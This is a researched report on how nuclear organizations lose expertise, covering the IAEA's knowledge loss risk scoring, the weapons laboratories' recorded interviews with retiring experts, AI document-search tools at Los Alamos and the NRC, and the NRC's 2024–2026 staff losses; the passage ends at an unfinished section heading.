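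The United States has a much larger reserve of pits. According to the Common Dreams article, it holds more than 15,000, including over 5,000 suitable for a strategic reserve. The article also reports that a 2006 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that pits would last at least 100 years. If that is right, NNSA has time to rebuild production slowly. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) accuses the agency of cutting safety corners to solve a problem that leading scientists say doesn't exist. But people lose production skills when they don't make pits, and a country that relied on old ones for several more decades would probably have to restart production again with few experienced people.

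Two unpublished studies could help settle how urgent the work is and what is delaying it. According to Common Dreams, JASON completed a new study in 2025 that NNSA has refused to release. *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the government has also withheld a study of pit production at Los Alamos and Savannah River, and that Nuclear Watch New Mexico has sued to obtain it.

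## How the IAEA has organizations score the risk of losing knowledge

By the time NNSA needed Fogbank again, almost everyone who knew how to make it had left. The IAEA wants managers to find such risks while the experts are still at work, so it publishes and teaches a method called knowledge loss risk assessment. Managers rate each person on how soon they may leave and how hard their knowledge is to replace, then multiply the two ratings to rank the posts.

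### A program of advice

The 2002 resolution covered the agency's work on nuclear science and technology in general. The IAEA says the program that followed was meant to help member states manage the risk of losing knowledge through staff shortages.

Power plants wanted something more practical. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2008) reports that in 2005 the IAEA began sending teams of international experts to plants, with help from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body. The teams used a self-assessment to show managers the state of their own programs. Early on, they visited Krško in Slovenia, Paks in Hungary, Kozloduy in Bulgaria and four other plants. Managers there asked for specific tools and often needed to know how to begin, according to Boyles and colleagues.

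Boyles's lecture takes its title from the guide the IAEA then produced, *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006). The guide is 31 pages long, and its 2017 successor is 77. Other reports in the series include *Knowledge Management for Nuclear Industry Operating Organizations* (2006) and *Knowledge management perspectives on outsourcing in operating nuclear power plants* (2019). In July 2025 the IAEA's *Publications advanced search* page listed 30 publications on nuclear knowledge management in five series, plus some outside any series.

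The agency also runs schools on nuclear knowledge management with the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, Italy. The timetable for the fourteenth school, in August 2018, set aside half an hour for the risk of knowledge loss, followed by a practical session (ICTP, 2018). It also listed a session earlier that morning on succession planning for technical experts at NNSA.

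The IAEA describes its 2017 guidance as expert opinion, not as recommendations that member states have agreed on, and it invites managers to adapt the scoring method. A regulator could presumably meet the agency's requirement for competent staff without scoring anyone.

### How the scoring works

The method comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government. Between 1980 and 2006, TVA cut its workforce from 53,000 to under 12,600 and hired very few beginners. About a third of the remaining workers could retire within five years. Boyles helped develop the method at TVA and took part in more than 20 IAEA projects after he retired.

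Organizations rate each employee from 1 to 5 on two factors. The attrition factor measures how soon the person will probably leave. The position factor measures how critical the person's knowledge is and how hard it would be to replace. The 2017 scales are as follows.

| Rating | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: knowledge and skills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; takes 3–5 years of training and experience; no ready replacement |
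| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, but with some documentation or some people at other sites who share it; takes 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but documented or shared by others on site; recruits can learn it in 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by clear procedures, or not critical to the mission; takes less than a year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; outside recruits need little training |

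The 2006 scales, as Boyles presented them, were much the same, except that they used fiscal years throughout and described the position ratings more briefly.

Employees give their own expected departure dates, or the personnel office calculates them from age and length of service. The employee's manager assigns the position factor. Kosilov (2011), in *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment*, describes two TVA specialists whose posts show what the manager should look for. One was the only person who could analyze why a wire or cable had failed. The other, in structural dynamics, shared most of the job's knowledge with two peers. Both were experts, but the cable post would probably rate a 5 on the IAEA's scale and the structural dynamics post a 3 or 4.

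The personnel office then multiplies the two ratings:

total risk factor = attrition factor × position factor

The result ranges from 1 to 25, and the IAEA divides the scale into four bands. The band names are easy to confuse, since "priority" ranks above "high importance."

| Total risk factor | Band | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | High priority | Act immediately, with dated plans for replacement, training and time working alongside the current holder |
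| 16–19 | Priority | Plan how and when to replace the person, including recruitment and training |
| 10–15 | High importance | Look ahead to how the organization will fill the post or cover the work |
| 1–9 | Important | Recognize what the post does and decide whether it needs a replacement |

Only three of the 25 possible combinations reach the top band. The next band contains just one, a 4 on both scales, because no two ratings multiply to 17, 18 or 19.

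After the management team reviews the scores, a supervisor usually writes a retention plan for each person in the top band. The plan often starts with an interview, but Boyles lists other options. The organization can train a successor, share an expert with another site, or bring back retirees. It can also "engineer it out," which means changing the equipment or dropping the task so that nobody needs the knowledge. The IAEA advises managers to consider how long the knowledge will stay relevant and what it would cost to keep.

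Managers then review progress, preferably once a year. The IAEA suggests counting measures such as interviews, experts at risk and visits to a knowledge database, and gives carrying out more than 80 percent of the retention plans as an example of success. These figures measure whether people carried out their plans, but not whether successors can do the work. Boyles and colleagues had also suggested tracking safety and human performance, which is closer to what a custodian needs to know.

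### Three invented posts

Suppose a regulator scores three of its staff:

| Post | Attrition factor | Position factor | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor physicist, aged 63, who retires next year and is the only person who understands an old safety code | 5 | 5 | 25 | High priority |
| Specialist in digital controls, aged 31, whom reactor companies often try to hire | 1 | 4 | 4 | Important |
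| Inspector in a team of four, all of whom retire in the fourth calendar year from now | 3 | 3 | 9 | Important |

The physicist is the sort of person TVA designed the method to find, and she gets the highest possible score, but the warning comes late. If the regulator had scored her every year, her total would have been 15 in the fourth year before she left and reached 20 only in the third. That would have left less than three years to prepare a successor for a job that takes three to five years to learn. The IAEA partly addresses this by advising a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, however far off their departure.

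That rule doesn't help with the controls specialist, because her knowledge rates only a 4, since some people elsewhere share it. She has given no departure date, so the personnel office assumes from her age that she will stay for decades. Her total is therefore also 4, which is in the lowest band. If she announced that she was leaving next year, her total would rise to 20, even though her knowledge would be the same. But she has good reason not to announce it until she has signed a contract with another employer.

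The regulator could score her risk better by using the rate at which similar specialists leave. If 30 percent of them resign each year, she has about an even chance of leaving within two years (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Averaging the attrition factor over the years in which she might leave gives about 3.8, and multiplying by 4 gives about 15. That is below the top band but high enough for the regulator to start planning to cover her work.

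The inspector's score is low for a different reason. His position factor is only 3 because his colleagues know the same things, and the calculation ignores when those colleagues will leave. If all four inspectors were due to retire next year, each would still score only 15, the maximum for a position factor of 3. None of their posts would be rated high priority, even though the regulator would lose the whole team's knowledge.

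For this reason the IAEA recommends a second assessment at the level of the department. Managers list the skills the department needs, count the employees who have each one, and repeat the count without the people they expect to leave. The 2017 guide gives the example of a five-person unit that runs a plant simulator. Three of the five are due to leave, and the unit will soon be short of people who know the turbine and licensing. It also needs three people who know instrumentation and control but has none. Scoring employees individually would not reveal that gap, because the scores cover only knowledge that employees already have.

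Even this small example seems to contain a mistake, because it shows one person left who knows the reactor when both employees marked as having that skill are due to leave. Perhaps the IAEA assumed that one would be replaced in time. A table of skills also lists skills person by person, so it can't show whether a team has learned to check each other's work, as the weapons designers did when they reviewed each other's predictions.

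### Evidence that it works

The IAEA claims that the method "has proved itself in nuclear power plants." The main support for this claim is a set of case studies of organizations that use the method or something like it, including the Czech utility ČEZ, Russia's Rosatom and the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The IAEA chose them as examples of good practice, and people who run a program have little reason to report that it made no difference. Organizations also continue to adopt the method. The South African power company Eskom, for example, includes the same position, attrition and total risk factors in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024). This is decent evidence that managers find the scoring usable, but little evidence of whether they lose less knowledge.

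TVA has published the most numbers. The 2007 results that Kosilov reproduces cover 11,816 people, only 12 of whom scored 20 or more. Boyles concluded that less knowledge was at risk than TVA had suspected. If the ratings were sound, TVA could concentrate on those 12 people instead of the thousands approaching retirement. But 30 of the 48 employees with unique knowledge had an attrition factor of 1, so they scored 5 and fell into the lowest band.

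TVA had 41 high-priority posts in April 2006, and by the following year the number had dropped by more than two-thirds. Retention plans may have contributed, but a post also stops being high-priority when an expert retires and a younger successor takes over, even if the successor learned nothing from the expert.

The closest thing to an independent evaluation is the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006), based on interviews with personnel staff and a check of their records. TVA's nuclear group, which had 23 of the 41 high-priority posts, had reported which of them needed retention plans and its progress on those plans, which varied. Three other divisions had reported nothing about their 18 posts. They may have been doing unreported work, but TVA's central personnel office had no way of knowing. By then TVA's program had won industry awards, and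 the inspectors called TVA a recognized best-practice organization.

The inspectors checked whether TVA was using the method, not whether successors learned what they needed. There is only indirect evidence on whether they did. Kosilov puts turnover in TVA's nuclear group at 74 percent in the decade after 1999, yet in 2007 the group restarted a reactor that had been shut down for 22 years, so it evidently kept or rebuilt enough competence for that. But it was also hiring and training many new people, so we can't tell how much the scoring contributed.

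A better test would compare plants that adopted the method with similar plants that didn't, or check whether departures from high-scoring posts caused more trouble than departures from other posts. The main reference list in the 2017 guide has 15 entries, 13 of them the IAEA's own publications, and none has a title that suggests such a test. *A proposed method for assessing knowledge loss risk with departing personnel* (Jennex, 2014) offers another way to judge what an organization would lose if a particular employee left, so a test could also show which method ranks people better.

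Such a test would be harder to run at a regulator, and nearly all the experience so far comes from power plants. Boyles and colleagues list the NRC among organizations that have "benchmarked" TVA's process, which may mean only that those organizations studied it. When a plant loses an expert, a repair may take longer and somebody will notice, but the loss may be harder to see at a regulator, where staff may just ask an applicant fewer hard questions.

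### The people who supply the ratings

Managers tend to give high position factors to their best performers. The IAEA warns against this, because someone can be excellent at a job that many others could do, and it relies on the management team's joint review to correct the ratings. Managers may also rate a position too low to avoid writing the retention plan that a high score requires, or too high because the score could help justify hiring a replacement early.

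Departure dates are no more reliable. More than 80 percent of TVA's employees voluntarily gave a retirement date, and the company assumed the rest would retire at 56, but the TVA Office of the Inspector General found that 64 percent of those who retired in fiscal 2005 left earlier than expected. Personnel staff attributed this to employees' unease about how managers would use the dates and their poor understanding of their retirement benefits. Leaving earlier than expected does more harm than leaving later, because a unique expert who is expected to leave in the fourth year scores 15 and, if she leaves next year instead, may never have had a dated replacement plan.

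Resignations are harder still to predict. Lecturers teaching the method at ICTP in September 2006 called the time rating the "retirement factor." The IAEA has since renamed it and now includes transfers and other departures, but a date based on age and length of service still predicts only retirement. TVA's 2007 ratings implied that about 2,600 people would leave within five years. About 6,700 had left in the previous eight years or so, or about 4,000 every five years. Job cuts explain part of the difference, but some of it is probably unexpected resignations.

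Experts can also rate themselves, which takes less of their time. They grade each piece of knowledge by whether anyone has documented it and whether anyone else in the department, organization or industry has it. Self-rating depends on experts being willing to share what they know, and the IAEA notes that some worry about losing their status or even their jobs. It also depends on experts recognizing what they know, and Boyles and colleagues point out that some critical steps are so ingrained that an expert may not think to mention them.

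Another difficulty, as Fogbank illustrates, is that a rating depends on what managers think the organization will need. If NNSA's predecessors had expected to need Fogbank again, many of the people who made it would have scored 25 in the early 1990s. Nobody expected this, so a manager could reasonably have rated their knowledge as non-critical, a 2. Their total would then have been 10, the same as for a clerk who was retiring the next year and whose procedures were well documented.

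## Recording what retiring experts know

When the IAEA's scoring method puts an employee in the top band, the retention plan often starts with an interview. The American weapons laboratories had already tried this in the 1990s, recording hundreds of hours of conversation with designers and engineers who had retired or soon would. The amount recorded and its cost are well documented, but there is much less evidence that anybody used the recordings.

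### Four kinds of record

Suppose a plant's operators always open a certain valve slowly, and the engineer who taught them to is about to retire. Her employer has several ways to record what she knows.

A document archive would hold the drawing of a valve and the procedure for opening it slowly. These documents are precise but seldom give reasons, so a successor in a hurry might decide that opening the valve slowly is only a habit. In a structured interview, someone who has read the documents asks a retiring engineer about each unusual step, and she explains that opening the valve quickly once shook a pipe loose. The interview captures only the reasons that the interviewer thinks to ask about and the engineer remembers.

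On a recorded panel, a former colleague might object that the pipe's poor supports were to blame, not the valve. A panel can capture such disagreements, but it takes several experts' time and produces hours of talk that are hard to search. An annotated case history sets out the events of the loose pipe in order, with the readings staff had at each stage and notes on what they misunderstood. A learner can stop partway and decide what they would have done. This is probably the best of the four for teaching, but it takes the most work to write, and hindsight can make events look tidier than they were.

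None of these records gives the learner any practice. The engineer may have recognized trouble from the sound of the pipe, and a recording could include that sound without teaching anyone to pick it out in a noisy plant. These records also wouldn't have recorded the impurity in Fogbank, because its makers didn't know about it.

### The recordings of the 1990s

The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that retired experts from the weapons laboratories were returning for videotaped interviews about details that nobody could get from blueprints. Scientists told the paper they expected the archives as a whole to preserve all the key secrets of half a century of weapons work.

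Sandia interviewed some experts alone and put others on panels that lasted about six hours, where an audience could ask questions. *TECH NUGGET–Knowledge Preservation*, an early summary of the project, reports about 60 interviews and 11 panels, totaling nearly 400 hours of video, almost all of it classified. If each panel ran six hours, the interviews averaged between five and six hours.

The best account of the whole effort is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of Energy's Efforts to Preserve the Knowledge Base Needed* (1998), an audit of six laboratories and plants. By then Sandia had made more than 870 tapes of 132 discussions. The project leader estimated the cost at $4.5 million, or about $34,000 per discussion. Los Alamos had recorded about 24 panels for an estimated $400,000, or about $16,700 each. Sandia's discussions cost about twice as much, but its estimate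 may include a pilot project to make the tapes searchable from a desktop computer. Los Alamos had no plans to digitize its tapes.

Livermore had recorded about 200 hours of interviews. The Pantex plant started a video project but dropped it because officials believed the tapes added nothing of value. It kept interviewing people and wrote up the results instead.

The auditors' main criticism was that the department's Office of Defense Programs had not made anyone responsible for deciding what the sites should record, when they should do it, or who would pay. A working group was drawing up common standards for indexing and storage, but it couldn't make the sites adopt them and had no control over funding. Los Alamos and the Kansas City plant had no overall plan. Sandia had a plan for its electronic archive, but the plan didn't cover which information to add first.

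The department agreed with the findings and named an official to oversee archiving. But according to its reply, it had already given archiving responsibilities to the holder of the same post in October 1997, the month the audit began, so naming someone had evidently not been enough. The department also said that paying for the work from the general weapons budget had "worked well," although officials at Pantex and the Y-12 plant told the auditors that they lacked the money to carry out their archiving plans.

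Outside pressure had not solved the problem either. In 1993 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, made a formal recommendation about keeping access to weapons expertise. In April 1998 the board's chairman was still telling the department what it would have to address before the board could close the matter (Conway, 1998). In a letter that July, a department official told the board that the department had written archiving into its production planning directive to help make archiving a continuing duty of ordinary managers (Ives, 1998).

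Later events suggest that large gaps remained. Y-12 told the auditors it had completed a project to capture knowledge of its critical production processes, yet two years later NNSA had few records of how Y-12 had made Fogbank. The audit doesn't list the processes, and the interviewers may well have left out Fogbank because nobody expected to need it. In 2014 the Inspector General reported that Pantex could not find the "as-built" definitions for 14 of 36 nuclear weapons. These definitions describe a weapon as workers actually made it. According to the Exchange Monitor, records for newly refurbished warheads were up to date, and the gaps were in the older ones.

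### Whether anyone used the recordings

Sandia's team had promised the people it interviewed that a new generation of engineers would be able to use the interviews from their own desks. But it was hard to find anything in the 400 hours of video, which would take someone ten weeks to watch at 40 hours a week. Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge* describes a proposed solution, in which staff transcribed the soundtrack and linked the words to points in the video so that engineers could search for a keyword and go straight to the relevant passage.

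This design was sensible but seems to have been hard to build. Route Fifty's *Application makes video library manageable with keywords* (2000) reports that Sandia was replacing search software it had developed with a commercial product. The leader of the knowledge preservation project said the old system had a lot of bugs. A team that practiced on mock nuclear devices still had to watch whole tapes of its exercises.

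The 1998 auditors assessed plans and progress but give no figures on how often engineers consulted the tapes. They took the value of the interviews as given. Sandia National Laboratories put the 2010 total for its general video service at more than 25,000 hours, watched by over 10,000 people, but that total includes live broadcasts and doesn't show how much the classified interviews were watched.

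A later Sandia project, started in 2019 to preserve what the laboratory's nuclear waste experts know, does have a usage figure. The laboratory went on to record workshops and interviews with these experts. Sandia Lab News' *Retaining knowledge of nuclear waste management* reports about 2,000 visits a month to the project's website from a program of 180 employees. That is about 11 visits per person a month, so the site was part of people's work. But the site also holds slides and links to documents, and a visit doesn't show that someone watched a recording or learned anything from it. The team had first asked groups of employees how they preferred to get information, which may be one reason employees kept returning.

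The evidence for using documents is better. Los Alamos took over the records of Rocky Flats, the closed pit factory. When the laboratory was planning a $2.5 million test, former Rocky Flats employees remembered that the plant had already done similar experiments. Staff found 29 useful documents within 20 minutes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the money went to something else. The U.S. Department of Energy also says the records saved several million dollars, including the money for a canceled study of plutonium metallurgy. The two accounts may describe the same event, and both come from organizations that had paid for the archive. Still, they describe a specific decision that old records changed, and no one has published a comparable example for the tapes.

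The archive was useful in this case because former employees remembered the experiments. Without them, the laboratory might never have looked. Haddal, Jones and colleagues, in *Safeguards Knowledge Management & Retention at U.S. National Laboratories*, describe the same difficulty among specialists in nuclear safeguards, the measures that verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Without an organized program, they write, staff may receive critical knowledge only if they know whom to ask and what to ask about. Their 2017 strategy for the laboratories therefore set separate objectives for capturing knowledge and encouraging people to use it.

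Old records can also mislead the people who find them. At Livermore, a physicist named Spriggs had films of nuclear tests rescanned to check computer codes against them. Discover's *Weapons Physicist Posts Declassified Nuclear Test Videos to YouTube* reports that some of the results analysts had taken from the films about 60 years earlier were off by 20 or perhaps 30 percent. He could correct them because the laboratories had kept the films as well as the results. A recorded interview has no underlying record to check it against, so if an expert misremembers something, a later viewer needs another source to discover the error.

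### AI search at the laboratories and the NRC

Better search might help if an archive's weakness is that people don't know what to ask for. Los Alamos recently launched a chatbot called Terrier on its classified network. Bartman (2026), in *Fetching for knowledge*, says it can search more than two million documents. It answers questions by finding relevant documents and basing its response on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This should make invented answers less likely, and it gives the user sources to check.

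Terrier also depends on a map of concepts that its developers built by interviewing weapons specialists. The map shows, for example, when physicists and manufacturers use different words for the same thing, so the interviews help people find documents even if nobody watches a recording of them. *Mapping knowledge for machines* (Bartman, 2025) reports that building the map had taken most of a decade. Older software for converting scanned pages into text often misread documents, so the system indexed them badly. The developers have since rescanned documents with better software and now use language models to summarize them and pick out keywords, which experts can review. The program's manager thinks people would do the job better but calculated that it would take one person about 2,000 years.

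According to *Archives for the future* (Snead, 2026), the laboratory's classified library holds tens of millions of items, so Terrier reaches only a fraction of them. An engineer whose search finds nothing can't conclude that nobody did the experiment. Bartman's articles don't include the number of users or how often the system misses a relevant document.

The NRC launched a similar tool, SimplifAI, in August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) explains that it uses an OpenAI model and answers questions using NRC documents. NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists the tool as deployed and says that it helps staff record and draw on what the agency already knows, which should reduce "the risks associated with staff attrition."

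One use is in reviewing power uprates, which are applications to run a reactor at higher power than its license allows. A review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of the agency. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes versions of the tool that compare an application with earlier ones and check it against questions that reviewers asked in the past. Those questions are valuable because they record what experienced people thought was missing from an applicant's case. But a new design may have a fault that no earlier application had, and a reviewer who relies on the old questions could miss it. NRC staff are also asking which of the old questions are still necessary.

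Nakanishi stresses that the tool needs carefully selected documents and that a person must stay involved, but he gives no error rates, and the NRC's inventory includes none. The agency could measure them fairly easily, as long as it does so before its experienced reviewers retire. Those reviewers could write questions they can already answer about past cases, then count how often the tool finds the right documents and how often it misstates their contents.

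The NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants newer employees to be able to "easily tap into decades of institutional knowledge," according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. She also wants staff to learn how to check and challenge what AI tools produce. Checking is harder for newer employees than for veterans, who already know roughly what the answer should be. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC official who worked on SimplifAI, expects users to bring their own institutional knowledge to it, which recent recruits don't yet have.

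### Help for apprentices or a cheap substitute

The best argument for recording experts is that there are too few of them to teach everyone. Los Alamos had 646 retirements and 3,353 new hires in 2021 and 2022, or about five new hires per retirement. *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes the laboratory's current recordings as a way to help mentor many people quickly. If newcomers can learn the history and vocabulary from a video, experts can spend their time on what must be taught in person. The head of the team that makes the videos says that a machinist needs hands-on work to learn how a good part smells or how the sparks should look.

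Recording an expert can also teach the employees who attend. At Sandia's sessions on nuclear waste, an expert spoke and then answered questions from 15 to 20 employees. The project's leader thought the questions were the most valuable part of an earlier workshop. An interview with only a technician and a camera doesn't give other employees this chance to learn during the recording. Sandia also keeps old weapon hardware for engineers to handle, which can teach them much more than drawings and reports alone, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Hardware from old nuclear weapons systems becomes valuable teaching resource*.

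The suspicion that managers buy recordings as a cheap substitute for on-the-job training comes from the difference in price. If an experienced engineer cost $150,000 a year in the 1990s, including overheads, Sandia's $4.5 million would have paid for 30 years of experts' time, or less than three months for each of its 132 discussions. Route Fifty's *Kansas City nuclear facility captures expert know-how* (2004) reports that some skills at the Kansas City plant took five to ten years to acquire on the job. A manager who can't afford to have a successor work beside an expert for that long can easily afford a few days of filming, and will have the tapes as a visible result.

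AI tools could make this more tempting. James Wolff, NNSA's chief information officer, said in March 2026 that because AI makes the agency more efficient, it could probably reduce the number of people supporting its mission, adding, "I will absolutely do that" (FedScoop, *Nuclear agency's top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce*). He was talking about efficiency in general, not weapons designers, and the NRC insists that its own tools don't replace expertise. In *The knowledge issue*, Kritter (2026), who runs the Los Alamos division responsible for the archive and Terrier, also stresses mentorship for lessons that people can't find in manuals or databases, but the people who build archives rarely decide how many experts an agency employs.

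## Staff losses at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC launched its AI search tool, SimplifAI, during one of its worst years for keeping staff in two decades. Auditors, senators and the agency's personnel officers have published figures that show roughly how many people left and why. It is much harder to tell whether the remaining staff can judge a reactor as well as their predecessors did.

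### Hiring for a wave that never came

After Congress offered tax incentives for nuclear energy in 2005, the NRC expected many companies to apply to build reactors. In 2007 it was preparing for at least 20 applications covering 29 reactors, and by 2010 it had about 4,000 employees, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the agency's recent direction. Most of the applications came to nothing. GAO later found that the NRC had expanded significantly for work that never arrived.

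The agency then shrank to 2,686 employees by January 2022, according to NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*, a set of written answers to senators. It had grown to 2,885 by January 19, 2025. By then it was expecting applications for advanced reactors, and GAO had reported in 2023 that the agency was struggling to hire and keep people to review them.

The NRC had already lost about 1,000 people between 2010 and 2024, as Freedom Bunker points out, but the recent losses reversed three years of growth rather than simply continuing a long decline. The earlier episode also shows a risk of hiring early. The NRC had to rely on a forecast that turned out to be badly wrong, while the invented regulator that hired replacements five years ahead knew how many reviewers it would need.

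### How the counts fit together

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost a net total of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, according to a GAO report of September 28, 2026 (GAO-26-108737). Freedom Bunker, which gives the underlying numbers, reports that headcount fell 16 percent, from 2,957 to 2,477, as about 740 people left and about 270 joined.

In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added only 59 (*Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The same numbers appear in the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), held a week earlier.

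| Source | Period | Staff counted | Left | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Bunker, from GAO's full report | July 2024 to June 2026 | All employees | About 740 | About 270 |
| NRC briefing, the source of Crowell's figures | January 1, 2025 to April 19, 2026 | Permanent staff, without the Inspector General's office | 510 | 59 |
| NRC year-end count | October 2024 to September 2025 | Apparently permanent staff only | 290 | 117 |

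The rows cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together, but they are consistent. Crowell's figures leave out the second half of 2024, before a federal hiring freeze began, and the last ten weeks of GAO's period, when hiring had resumed. Subtracting his figures from GAO's leaves about 230 departures and 210 hires, some of them temporary staff or employees of the Inspector General. In the rest of GAO's period, the NRC replaced nearly everyone who left, so almost all the net loss happened during Crowell's 16 months.

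The attrition rates differ for a similar reason. GAO put the NRC's attrition at 12.4 percent for fiscal 2025, up from 7.6 percent a year earlier. At its *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2025), the NRC had projected 10.8 percent, or 291 departures, and its year-end count was 290. The gap between the rates probably comes mostly from temporary employees, because the NRC planned to include them in its year-end figures only from fiscal 2026.

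Both rates are well above normal. Jennifer Golder, the NRC's chief human capital officer, told the commissioners that over the past 20 years attrition had ranged from 5 percent to 11 or 12 percent and had usually been about 7 percent. As recently as December 2024, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) concluded that the agency's efforts to retain staff were effective. It also called the agency's recruitment data "incomplete and unreliable," so small differences between the counts may mean little.

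### Why people left and few replaced them

The NRC's projection implies a permanent staff of about 2,700. At a normal attrition rate of 7 percent a year, the agency would have lost about 250 people in Crowell's 16 months, but about 260 more than that left. It also hired about 190 fewer people than the roughly 250 it needed to replace the ordinary leavers. On this rough calculation, the hiring shortfall accounts for around two-fifths of the net loss.

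The hiring freeze began in January 2025 and lasted a year. To fill a post, the NRC had to show that the post was critical to its mission and on a list approved by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. Either the executive director or the commission also had to approve each exception. By the NRC's figures, it hired 12 people and lost 175 in the last six months of fiscal 2025. It cut its average time to hire from 137 days in 2024 to 53 days for outside candidates by May 2026, but it had few posts to offer during the freeze.

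Two-thirds of the 510 people who left were retiring. Age explains why so many could retire, but not the timing, because a workforce doesn't age enough in one year to raise its attrition rate from 7.6 to 12.4 percent. In exit surveys, people gave telework limits, stress and pay as their main reasons for leaving. The NRC had been bringing its staff back to the office under a policy of the new administration.

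The government also offered employees deferred resignation, under which they agreed to leave later and went on administrative leave until then. At the NRC, 112 people accepted, about a fifth of the 510. The NRC told senators that all employees were eligible, so it excluded no one for holding a critical post. According to Golder, most of the 112 formally left at the beginning of January 2026, so some would have stopped working months before they appeared in the statistics as departures.

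Reactor companies were hiring too. Ho Nieh, who became the NRC's chairman in January 2026, said companies were paying NRC staff "far more than the federal government pays." Freedom Bunker reports that half of the outside stakeholders GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff, and that investors put $4.6 billion into American nuclear startups in 2026.

The effect of reorganization is harder to measure. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to restructure and rewrite its rules. The new structure took effect in June 2026, after most of the departures, but staff had spent a year not knowing where they would end up. Mike King, the executive director, called the uncertainty "a major source of anxiety." The agency planned no layoffs and let only four people go during the two years GAO reviewed, but it did intend to shrink partly through attrition.

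Nobody can divide the 510 neatly among these causes. For example, a 62-year-old engineer might dislike the new office rules, accept deferred resignation, and then join a reactor company, but the personnel office would probably record her departure as a retirement.

### Who left

Golder said many of those who left had long service and deep knowledge. A group of senior leaders left at about the same time, some for industry, which she said created a "knowledge vacuum" that put great pressure on supervisors.

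The most detailed evidence is a list the NRC gave the Senate of the 112 people who took deferred resignation. Fifty-one had "senior" in their job titles, and another 15 were managers or heads of offices, including the general counsel. The office that licenses reactors lost 24 people, including civil, electrical and geotechnical engineers and a senior specialist in reliability and risk. The research office lost 10, including an engineer who worked on advanced reactors.

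The four regional offices, which carry out most inspections, lost 35 staff. Seven of them were senior resident inspectors, who lead the inspectors stationed full-time at a plant. Six of the seven worked in Region II, which covers the Southeast. By June 2025 the agency was advertising for senior resident inspectors at seven sites. It probably filled most such posts by promoting other inspectors, which would have left gaps in more junior posts.

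The list covers only about a fifth of those who left, and people who accept such an offer may differ from people who retire without one. Job titles also don't show whether a colleague had the same knowledge as the person who left, which the position factor in the IAEA's scoring method is meant to measure.

King told the commissioners in May 2026 that the NRC had not done detailed succession planning for about 18 months because it was busy shrinking and reorganizing. The agency gave supervisors toolkits for collecting information from departing staff, but only two employees supported its knowledge management program.

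The main source of young replacements is an apprenticeship for science and engineering graduates. After three months of basic training, apprentices spend five months in each of three jobs, at least one of them in a regional office or at a site. The July 2026 cohort was to have 30 apprentices, compared with 23 to 25 in earlier ones, and the NRC now recruits every year instead of every two. But Commissioner Douglas Weaver told senators that apprentices are not fully qualified when they finish. When Weaver asked how many earlier apprentices had stayed, the personnel officers had the data but not with them. Crowell complained that senior people would "be replaced by interns and fellows," according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

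### Hiring and pay powers that the NRC hardly used

Before the losses began, Congress had given the NRC new powers over hiring and pay through the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, a law meant to speed up reactor licensing. The agency can fill posts without the usual competitive procedure (direct hire), set pay outside the normal federal rules (compensation flexibility), and award bonuses for joining the agency or for good performance.

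GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 existing employees, an average of about $18,600 each, and had not used the other two powers.

This seems to conflict with what the NRC told the Senate. When senators asked how it had used the act's powers, the NRC said it had made 27 hires "using direct hire authorities" since October 2024, but didn't name the authorities. If GAO is right, the NRC must have used older ones that other federal bodies also have, which the senators hadn't asked about.

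NRC officials gave GAO several reasons for holding back on higher pay. The reorganization had just finished, and they wanted a full inventory of staff and skills before deciding where to spend the money. They also said it would be hard to justify a raise for a few specialists without raising pay for everyone in the same job series. The agency charges applicants and license holders for its work, so higher pay would probably mean higher fees.

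These difficulties are real, but specialists were leaving while the NRC waited to learn which ones it most needed to keep. It did pay retention incentives under other rules, but King said that for higher-graded staff these were running into legal limits on total pay.

Still, the unused powers would not have prevented most of the losses. Direct hire is of little use to an agency under a hiring freeze. Higher pay would have addressed only one of the three main reasons departing staff gave in exit surveys, and few federal salaries could match an offer from a well-funded startup. NRC officials and most stakeholders told GAO that the powers gave the agency useful flexibility, but they were unsure whether the powers were enough. The NRC had set no metrics for judging whether the powers worked. In 2023, GAO had similarly found that the agency had not evaluated its existing recruitment and retention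 incentives.

### The missing forecast

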